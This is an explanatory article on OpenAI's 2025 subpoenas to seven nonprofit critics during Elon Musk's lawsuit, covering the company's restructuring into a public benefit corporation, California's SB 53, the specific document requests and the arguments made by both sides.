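# OpenAI's 2025 Subpoenas to Nonprofit Critics and Legal Pressure on AI Watchdogs

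## The Musk lawsuit, OpenAI's restructuring and the groups that opposed it

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it and demanded information about their funders, their contacts and their work on its restructuring. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk at the time, and said it was looking for links between the groups and Musk or other competitors. The groups said OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

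A subpoena is a legal demand to hand over documents or to testify. In an American federal case, a party's lawyer usually issues it under the court's authority without a judge reading it first, so receiving one is no sign of whether a judge would enforce it. Subpoenas are part of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence from the other and from nonparties, meaning people or groups on neither side of the case. All seven groups were nonparties in Musk's case, though one of them, Encode, had filed an amicus brief, a written argument in which a nonparty advises the court on a question before it.

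### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The incorporation papers described a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person", a phrase that a later campaign echoed in its name. Donors gave about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024).

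In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than donations seemed likely to cover, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The subsidiary capped what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the whole organization. The board used that control in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive, though he returned within days.

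The plan that OpenAI announced on 27 December 2024 would have ended this arrangement. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors have to weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The PBC would run and control the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued mainly that it needed the change to raise capital. Investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares, and in the latest funding rounds they had insisted on terms that let them drop some commitments, or take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

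Critics called this a conversion from nonprofit to for-profit, a description OpenAI disputes. In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be one of the best-resourced in history. That is accurate, but under the December plan the nonprofit would have lost control of the business, which was what most of the critics cared about.

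Two state officials had the power to challenge the plan on the public's behalf. One was Kathy Jennings, attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies in this case as "all of humanity". She opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The other was Rob Bonta, attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. He supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Advocacy groups generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so much of the campaign against the restructuring consisted of letters and petitions to these two offices.

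On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder, a decision Fortune (2025) reported as a reversal. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, and the cap on profits would go. OpenAI's announcement (2025) credited "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general. How much the civic leaders contributed is hard to say, since only the attorneys general could credibly threaten to go to court. OpenAI still disputed their case. Ten days later, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that a 9 April petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations advanced "serious misconceptions".

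The May announcement did not fix the size of the nonprofit's stake, and it gave no detail on how the nonprofit would exercise control or who would have final authority over safety. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), published on 11 September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, put the stake at more than $100 billion. The attorneys general did not settle the remaining terms until late October, so the groups that received subpoenas in August and September were still campaigning while both regulators were deciding.

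OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

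Neither attorney general objected, but each attached conditions. Those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) go some way towards meeting the critics:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions those directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
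- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported concerns about the deal among experts and advocates. One weak point is that the Foundation's board, which controls the company, has mostly the same members as the company's own board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also took a seat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave that board within a year.

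### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after a dispute over who would control a possible for-profit arm. By OpenAI's account, he had demanded a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive, and the other founders refused. He founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, then withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. On 5 August 2024 he filed a new suit, *Musk v. Altman* (case 4:24-cv-04722), in federal court in Oakland. OpenAI later issued the subpoenas in this case.

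Musk's central accusation is that Altman and Brockman took his donations by promising that OpenAI would be a charity, then turned it into a business. By November 2024 the complaint had grown to 26 claims, xAI had joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft was among the defendants. On 29 November Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked the restructuring, among other things, until trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it.

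Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) was more sympathetic to him on the restructuring than the result suggests. His claim depended on whether his gifts, which came to more than $44 million, had created a charitable trust that OpenAI was bound to honour. There was no contract or deed of gift. Musk relied on emails, including one from September 2017 in which he refused to fund OpenAI further unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman's reply that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called his chances on this claim a toss-up, which was not enough for an injunction.

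She then went further than she needed to, writing that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach of it would serve the public interest, and that the harm is significant and irreparable when public money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered an early trial on that claim in the autumn of 2025. Her refusal therefore left open whether the restructuring was lawful. On Musk's other requests, she found almost no evidence for the alleged boycott of OpenAI's competitors and ruled that he had no standing to bring the self-dealing claim.

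On 10 February 2025, while that decision was pending, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets, on behalf of a consortium that included xAI, several investment firms and some backers not named in the letter. The board unanimously rejected it four days later. Gonzalez Rogers remarked in a footnote that the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm. That seems fair, because Musk was trying to acquire the charity's assets while arguing that no transfer of them should go ahead.

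OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in the same lawsuit on 9 April 2025, alleging that the bid was a sham and part of a long campaign to damage a competitor. OpenAI later used this allegation as its main ground for asking outsiders about Musk. The lawsuit continued after the restructuring. A day after the October deal, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

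Meta, which develops its own AI models, opposed the plan as Musk did. It urged Bonta to block the plan in a letter that Reuters saw and The News International reported. OpenAI therefore had two wealthy rivals that wanted the same outcome as the nonprofits. This helps explain why the company's questions extended beyond Musk, but it is no evidence that the rivals and the nonprofits worked together.

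### The seven groups

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report for The Verge (Field, 2025), named all seven recipients. They range from a community foundation older than the computer industry to a watchdog with one employee. A watchdog here means an independent group that checks whether AI developers do what they promised and publicises the result.

| Group | Origin and size | Record on OpenAI |
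|---|---|---|
| Encode | Launched in July 2020 as a youth group; three staff, and a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries | Amicus brief against the restructuring, December 2024; supported SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | Founder Tyler Johnston is the only employee; income under $75,000 in the year before the subpoenas | *The OpenAI Files*; an open letter on the restructuring with more than 10,000 signatures |
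| San Francisco Foundation | Founded in 1948; a community foundation that funds Bay Area nonprofits | Pressed Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets, including through a January 2025 petition |
| Ekō | Founded in 2011 as SumOfUs; an international online campaign group | Opposed the restructuring |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Founded in 2014; works on large-scale risks from technology | March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause on AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4; rates OpenAI and other developers on safety |
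| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Legal nonprofit founded by the lawyer Tyler Whitmer | Helped lead the Not For Private Gain campaign |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Small advocacy group concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit status | Backed AB 501, a California bill that might have barred the conversion |

Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded at 15, had the most direct connection to the lawsuit. It had co-sponsored SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. It submitted its brief on 27 December 2024, the same day OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring and took no position on his antitrust claims. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. The court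 accepted Encode's brief and one from Delaware's attorney general, but later rejected a similar filing by former OpenAI employees.

Encode argued mainly from Delaware law, under which the nonprofit's directors had a duty to advance its mission, whereas the directors of a PBC need only balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests and owe the public no duty that it could enforce. OpenAI's charter also commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and Encode asked in its brief how a company that owed investors a return could do that. It also quoted a 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode concluded that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Two prominent AI researchers,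 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, supported the filing in the press release from Encode (2024).

The October 2025 terms address some of Encode's objections. The Foundation kept the power to appoint directors, and the duty to balance interests no longer applies to safety decisions. Encode wrote before these terms existed, and the plan it opposed had neither feature.

The brief also included the standard declaration that no party's lawyer had written any of it and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it. The declaration did not cover Encode's general funding, which OpenAI later asked about.

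The Midas Project and another advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of how OpenAI went from research nonprofit to large business. *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. The Midas Project also published an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation's concern was narrower and more traditional. It wanted independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets and an answer to how much of the new company the nonprofit would own. The foundation met OpenAI's representatives months before it was subpoenaed and says they did not answer its questions.

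Not For Private Gain was a joint campaign that argued against the December plan to both attorneys general. LASST's founder, Whitmer, had also signed Encode's brief as its outside counsel, so the people working on this were a small group who knew each other. After the October deal, the campaign compared the outcome with the original proposal, which would have given the nonprofit's charitable work no explicit connection to AI safety. It also promised to monitor whether OpenAI kept to the new terms.

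### SB 53

Encode had also supported SB 53, a California AI safety bill, as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported. OpenAI's demands to Encode covered that work too, although it had nothing to do with Musk.

SB 53 applies to companies that train the AI models requiring the most computing power, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who warn of serious dangers. Large developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The bill was still before the legislature when a process server knocked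 on Johnston's door on 19 August 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

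## What OpenAI demanded, from whom and when

OpenAI and the nonprofits disagree about why the company sent the subpoenas, but they largely agree on what it asked for. On 10 October 2025, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted on X the full list of requests OpenAI had sent to Encode. He later posted the subpoena sent to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed the Encode list and collected posts from both sides in *OpenAI #15*. He openly condemns OpenAI's conduct in this affair, but the wording of the requests comes from Kwon.

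### Order and manner of service

OpenAI issued at least ten subpoenas to these critics, one to each of the seven organisations and one to each of three people who run or work for them.

| Organisation | When it received a subpoena | Person who also received one |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025 | Nathan Calvin, general counsel |
| The Midas Project | 19 August | Tyler Johnston, founder |
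| Ekō | Early September | None reported |
| FLI | 2 October | Max Tegmark, president, in August |
| CANI | By September | None reported |
| LASST | By mid-October | None reported |
| San Francisco Foundation | By mid-October | None reported |

Field gives no dates for the last three. CANI was already among the groups facing subpoenas when the San Francisco Standard wrote about them in September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

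Encode and Calvin were probably the first to receive subpoenas. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates theirs to early August. Calvin remembers his arriving on a Tuesday evening, which would make it August 5 or perhaps August 12. He and his wife were sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door.

When Calvin made this public, the deputy was one of the details that most alarmed people. Kwon replied that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, and that deputies often work part-time as process servers, the people who deliver legal papers. This is plausible, because Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* places the visit in Washington, DC, which has no sheriff of its own, so the deputy was very likely doing a private job.

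Kwon also said that the server had telephoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit "should not have been a surprise". According to Al-Sibai, Calvin had told the San Francisco Standard about several days of strange calls before the deputy came. These may well be the calls Kwon meant. If so, the two accounts agree that someone called ahead, but it is unclear whether the caller explained why.

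Johnston was travelling in California at 7:07 pm on 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma messaged him that a man was knocking with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for The Midas Project and one for himself. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* later described this as a visit to Johnston's home by representatives of the company. The headline overstates what happened, since the visitor was a hired process server, Johnston was not there, and nobody has described any threat apart from the subpoenas themselves.

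Federal rules require someone to deliver a subpoena to the person it names, so a visit to that person's home is normal. Naming Calvin, Johnston and Tegmark individually was a less obvious choice. A lawyer might do this to reach messages on a person's own phone or email account, which an employer can say it does not hold. The choice to name individuals also bothered Calvin, who wrote that people might have believed OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had sent one subpoena to Encode's corporate address, asking about its funders and any contact with Musk. Johnston says his personal subpoena was identical to the one for The Midas Project, where he is the only employee.

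### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon's excerpt lists nine requests. Several of them refer to "Your or ENCODE's" activities, which suggests that he took the text from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally. In paraphrase, OpenAI asked for:

1. All documents and communications about any part that Musk, his companies or his associates played in founding Encode.
2. All documents and communications about any involvement by Musk, his companies, FLI, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg in what Encode did or said about OpenAI or the lawsuit, including its lobbying and policy positions.
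3. All communications with any of the people and organisations in request 2 about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and all documents that refer to those communications.
4. All documents and communications about gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk or his companies to Encode or Calvin, whether direct or indirect, and whether anyone made them or only considered them.
5. Documents sufficient to identify every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution.
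6. All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and about any actual or possible change to it.
7. All documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk in Encode's work on the bill.
8. All documents and communications about any involvement by Musk in the open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring.
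9. All documents and communications about the $97.4 billion offer of 10 February 2025, or about any other bid for OpenAI or its assets.

Most of the requests that mention Musk also name Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink and a former OpenAI board member.

Six of the nine requests (1 to 4, 8 and 9) concern Musk, his associates or the takeover bid. The other three (5 to 7) are not limited to those subjects, so Encode would have had to answer them in full even if, as Calvin says, it had never had any contact with Musk.

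Even the six requests go somewhat beyond Musk. Request 9 covers a bid by anyone. Requests 2 and 3 cover Meta and Zuckerberg. The reason emerged on 21 August, when OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the letter of intent behind his bid. Fortune (2025) reported that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. Requests 2 and 3 also cover FLI, a nonprofit that does not compete with OpenAI. Taken literally, request 3 required Encode to hand over every message it had exchanged with FLI about OpenAI, including messages that did not mention Musk.

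Request 4, on money from Musk, is the easiest to connect to the lawsuit. Even Mowshowitz, who objected to nearly every other request, did not fault OpenAI for this one.

Request 5 would have taken the least work of the three unlimited requests because it covered only "documents sufficient to show", not "all documents". A list of donors with amounts and dates would probably have been enough, though it would still have given OpenAI the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money.

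Request 6 covers much more material. Encode had filed a brief and joined two public campaigns about OpenAI's structure. A full answer would have included most of Encode's work on the company, including drafts, strategy discussions and correspondence with allies.

Request 7, on SB 53, drew the most criticism. It mentions Musk only after the word "including", so the request isn't limited to his involvement. Kwon answered that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers on each side then negotiate them down. He added that critics were focusing on one word and ignoring hundreds of others that made the real concern clear. He has a point about "all", which appears in eight of the nine requests, but request 7 would be about SB 53 even without that word.

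The recipients described the demands a little more loosely than the subpoenas were worded. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests mentions these groups. Calvin was describing what he would have had to hand over, given what his files on SB 53 and the restructuring contained. His account of the effect is fair, but a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI had singled these people out.

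### How the demands to the other groups differed

OpenAI's lawyers used a common template and adjusted it for each recipient. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, compared the subpoenas sent to Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced. By his account, all four groups had to identify every funder and produce everything they had on OpenAI's governance. Page had worked with several of them on the Not For Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral, but his description matches the subpoenas that Kwon published.

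The subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out when he posted it. Unlike Encode's, it asked for documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity. Johnston said it demanded "practically speaking, a list" of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview reported by Landymore, he dropped "practically speaking" and said that OpenAI had asked for every former employee the group had spoken to and what it had said to them. His earlier wording is more accurate, because OpenAI demanded documents about the restructuring, which would have revealed the names.

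A complete answer from The Midas Project would have revealed to OpenAI which of its former staff had spoken in confidence for *The OpenAI Files*, along with private information about people who had signed the group's open letter.

LASST's subpoena covered two bills, AB 501 and SB 1047, according to Field. A lawyer could at least argue that AB 501 was related to Musk's suit, since both threatened OpenAI's conversion. But SB 1047, the vetoed AI safety bill, had no more to do with OpenAI's corporate structure than SB 53 did. Someone must have decided to put SB 53 in Encode's subpoena and SB 1047 in LASST's, and Kwon's remark about standard language does not explain that choice.

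Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, said OpenAI asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then requested everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. She called the request "quite over-broad". She said the foundation had already told OpenAI, at their meeting months earlier, that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

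Less is public about the other two groups, FLI and CANI. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said only that the subpoenas to FLI and Tegmark were "quite broad", like Encode's. On CANI, the San Francisco Standard quoted OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary, who spoke generally about the subpoenaed groups and said the company wanted transparency about who funded them.

### What the groups handed over

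Encode gave OpenAI no documents. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode sent a formal written response stating that Musk did not fund it and that it would not turn anything over. Calvin said of OpenAI, "They have not said anything since." In his thread on X, he called the response an objection that explained why Encode would not provide its private communications, and he again said that OpenAI never replied.

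Kwon's version is compatible with this. He wrote that the lawyers on both sides had been civil to each other, and that Calvin's counsel had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond on others. Those exchanges could have happened before or alongside the objection. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but concluded, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Neither man claims that OpenAI offered to drop or narrow any of the nine requests, although Kwon had described that kind of negotiation as normal.

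Under the federal rules, a nonparty that makes such an objection in writing and on time does not have to produce documents until the other side obtains a court order. OpenAI would have had to seek that order through a motion to compel, which asks a judge to enforce the subpoena. Neither Calvin nor Kwon mentions such a motion, and press coverage of the seven groups reports none. The coverage also does not report that any of the groups filed a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena. As far as is known, no judge ruled on what these nonprofits had to give OpenAI.

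OpenAI did go to court over its subpoena to another nonparty, Meta. Meta objected in July, and in August OpenAI asked the judge to order Meta to comply, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. OpenAI wanted Meta's documents about Musk's takeover bid and about any restructuring of OpenAI, which overlapped with its requests to the nonprofits. Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Musk's lawyers told the court on 26 August that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case.

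The magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes over evidence, ruled against OpenAI for the time being. Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that further discovery on the offer and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg would have to wait.

This may help explain why OpenAI left Encode's objection unanswered. By OpenAI's account, Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the bid, yet the company still could not get Meta's documents. Its chances of getting documents about the bid from a three-person nonprofit were surely worse. OpenAI still sent more subpoenas after the ruling. Ekō received one in early September and FLI received one on 2 October. FLI's came eight days before Kwon wrote that discovery had closed, which left very little time to search for documents, let alone argue about them.

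Johnston found a lawyer, compared notes with other recipients and learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable. Field wrote in October that Johnston, too, had been able "for now" to avoid providing everything OpenAI had asked for, which leaves open whether he provided some of it. Field does not report what the other five groups sent back, so OpenAI may have received material from them even if it got none from Encode.

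### How the subpoenas became public

The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, while SB 53 was still awaiting a decision. Its reporter, Emily Shugerman, wrote that OpenAI had demanded documents from Encode about Musk's role in founding the group and any communications among Encode, Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin told her that no such documents existed. At that point the subpoenas looked like a narrow, if misguided, search for links to two billionaires, and Mowshowitz wrote that he had believed they went no further.

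Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before disclosing the request about the bill. He told Goldman that he did not want the bill to "become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting" during negotiations. Calvin said that a LinkedIn post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then gave him another reason to speak. Lehane had written that the company "worked to improve" the bill, which was not how Calvin remembered it.

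He revealed in his thread on Friday 10 October that OpenAI had demanded his communications about SB 53, and he accused the company of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston replied the same day with his own account. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon also responded that day, arguing that Encode's brief in Musk's case raised legitimate questions about who was behind it. He posted the nine requests so that people could judge for themselves. Posting them confirmed what Calvin had said about SB 53. When Johnston pointed out that The Midas Project had filed nothing in the lawsuit, Kwon applied the same explanation to groups that had campaigned against the restructuring, and he also published Johnston's subpoena.

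On 15 October, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, all issued in the Musk case. Until then, the public knew of only a handful of recipients.

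## OpenAI's reasons for the subpoenas

OpenAI has publicly defended the subpoenas mostly through Kwon's posts on X and through Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company who was once Governor Newsom's chief of staff. OpenAI referred Fortune to Kwon's post about Encode, and it gave Field no comment before The Verge published her report. Kwon and O'Leary relied on OpenAI's earlier accusation in court that Musk was running a campaign to damage the company.

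### Musk's alleged campaign

OpenAI set out this accusation in its April 2025 counterclaims. By its account, Musk left in 2018 predicting that OpenAI would fail, could not bear to see ChatGPT succeed without him, and decided to bring the company down while he built a competitor. OpenAI alleged a long series of attacks:

- In March 2023 Musk incorporated xAI without announcing it. Days later he backed a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI said would have stalled it while xAI caught up.
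- A few weeks after that, his personal lawyer demanded internal documents from OpenAI on behalf of a worried former donor, without mentioning xAI. Two weeks after getting access, Musk attacked OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft on national television.
- In November 2023, on the day Altman agreed terms for his return, Musk shared a letter that purported to come from unhappy OpenAI employees and that many people recognised as a hoax.
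- In 2024 he sued twice. He also urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make the nonprofit auction its assets.
- In January 2025 he privately encouraged investors to stay out of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank.
- In February 2025 he made the $97.4 billion offer.

OpenAI called the offer a sham because the letter came with no evidence of financing and none of the investors had examined the business. It alleged that the price was a joke based on a character's name in an Iain Banks science fiction novel. Ron Baron, one of the backers, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million. According to OpenAI, he also suggested that the point was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at the company.

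OpenAI's two legal claims both rest on the offer. They are unfair competition under California law and interference with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. OpenAI used the earlier episodes to show a pattern and a motive. It needed both because it sought punitive damages, which require something like malice, and an injunction, which depends on whether Musk is likely to do something similar again.

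Secret funding of nonprofits would matter on this theory. If Musk had paid for a petition to the attorneys general, or had recruited a group to file a brief on his side, the seemingly independent opposition would have been another attack by a competitor, and good evidence that he would continue his attacks. It would also have hurt Musk's own case. OpenAI accused him of "pretending to represent the public", and Encode had told the court that blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. A judge would have had reason to discount Encode's argument if Musk had been behind it.

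The counterclaims may also explain why OpenAI's lawyers listed FLI alongside Musk and Meta in their requests to Encode. OpenAI did not accuse FLI or any other nonprofit critic in the counterclaims. But FLI had published the open letter calling for the moratorium, and OpenAI treated that letter as one of Musk's first moves against the company.

Some of OpenAI's critics accepted part of this reasoning. Michael Page, the former litigator who had campaigned with several of the groups, wrote in a post preserved by Mowshowitz that the counterclaims did give OpenAI a right to relevant information from third parties. But he said the requests had to be narrow and well founded, and he thought they were neither. Joshua Achiam, who criticised the subpoenas from inside OpenAI, still wrote that "Elon is certainly out to get us" and that Musk had "an extensive reach".

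On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, as Reuters reported in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). At least three of the seven groups (The Midas Project, Ekō and FLI) received their subpoenas after this ruling, so OpenAI was gathering evidence for claims that a judge had allowed to go ahead. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the judge had decided only that the claims could succeed if the facts were as alleged, not that they were true.

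The ruling was also narrower than the headlines about a "years-long harassment campaign" suggest. The two claims that survived were about Musk publicising his offer (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). California's litigation privilege protects most of what people say and file in the course of a lawsuit, but the judge held that Musk's dealings with the media over the bid were too far removed from the court case to qualify (Mealey's, 2025, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*). OpenAI could still use outside campaigns as evidence of motive, but they were not closely related to what it had to prove.

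### Kwon's argument

Kwon began with Encode's brief. He wrote that Encode was one of the first third parties to file in support of Musk, that it had not fully disclosed its funding, and that it was strange for a safety group to side with Musk. He thought this raised "legitimate questions about what is going on".

The last of these points has some merit. In its counterclaims, OpenAI had cited a study of AI companies' risk management in which xAI scored zero out of five. If OpenAI's managers considered Musk the least safety-minded of their competitors, they may well have wondered why a safety group was helping him. But Encode could simply answer that it had backed Musk only on the restructuring. The AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to Kwon that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the change, so no hidden sponsor was needed to explain Encode's position.

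Kwon's point about funding is also weaker than he implied. American charities generally do not have to publish their donors' names, so many of them have funding that is "not fully disclosed."

Kwon then argued that anyone who steps into active litigation becomes subject to its ordinary procedures. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". This concern extends beyond Musk and best explains why OpenAI asked about every funder. Money can pass through a company or another charity before it reaches a nonprofit. If OpenAI had asked only whether Musk was a donor, Encode could have truthfully said no without knowing where all its money originally came from. With a full list of funders, OpenAI could have checked the sources itself.

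Kwon's explanation for asking about SB 53 was much thinner. He said OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill, because Encode had publicly linked itself to both. That could justify asking who paid for the SB 53 campaign, but not asking for every document about the bill. Kwon denied that the company was retaliating against supporters of regulation. He wrote that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards, had signed the EU's code of practice for AI, and had left its staff free to support SB 1047.

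Kwon justified the subpoenas to groups that had filed nothing in the case by citing the timing of their opposition. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations "joined in" and campaigned against the restructuring, and that some were "suddenly newly formed". His example was The Midas Project. It is fair to be curious about new groups with unknown backers, but four of the seven recipients (the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, FLI and Encode) existed years before Musk sued. By OpenAI's own account, the possible restructuring also became public in about the autumn of 2024, shortly after Musk filed his federal suit. Groups that cared about the restructuring would have become active then whether or not he had gone to court.

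Kwon also argued that a subpoena is "a routine step in litigation" that assigns no fault and is not a separate legal action against the recipient. He is right that being subpoenaed is not an accusation. His defence of the word "all" also has a practical basis. A lawyer who has not seen the files does not know what the important documents look like, and the other side can use a carefully worded request as an excuse to leave documents out.

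Finally, Kwon said that groups without relevant information "can simply respond that way". A group that had never dealt with Musk could answer the questions about him in a sentence, but such a response doesn't work for the requests about governance and SB 53.

OpenAI got some outside support from the litigator Ray Seilie, who argued that a company bent on harassment would have demanded depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath, often for most of a day. The rules give this argument some force. A nonparty can hold off a demand for documents by sending a written objection, as Encode did, but it usually has to ask a court to step in to avoid a deposition. Depositions would therefore have been much harder on Calvin and Johnston. They would also have cost OpenAI more, since its lawyers would have had to prepare for and attend each one. Seilie's point is evidence against the idea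 that OpenAI was doing everything it could to hurt these groups, but it is less useful for judging whether the company was content to put some pressure on them at little expense.

### O'Leary and hidden funders

O'Leary's argument depended less on the lawsuit. She told the San Francisco Standard that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". The Decoder reported that she said OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers held what she described as billions of dollars' worth of shares in its competitors.

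The nonprofits' funding could be a problem even if Musk wasn't involved. OpenAI had said it needed the restructuring to raise capital, so anyone with a large stake in another AI company stood to gain if regulators blocked it. A donor with such a stake might sincerely care about AI safety and still have a conflict of interest that the attorneys general would want to know about.

The general principle is sound, because companies do sometimes pay for campaigns that look like the work of concerned citizens, and legislators and voters reasonably give such campaigns less weight once they know who paid. This is why lobbying laws require disclosure and why courts ask those who file amicus briefs to declare who funded the briefs. The groups were demanding more openness from OpenAI, so they were poorly placed to argue that nobody should ask about their interests.

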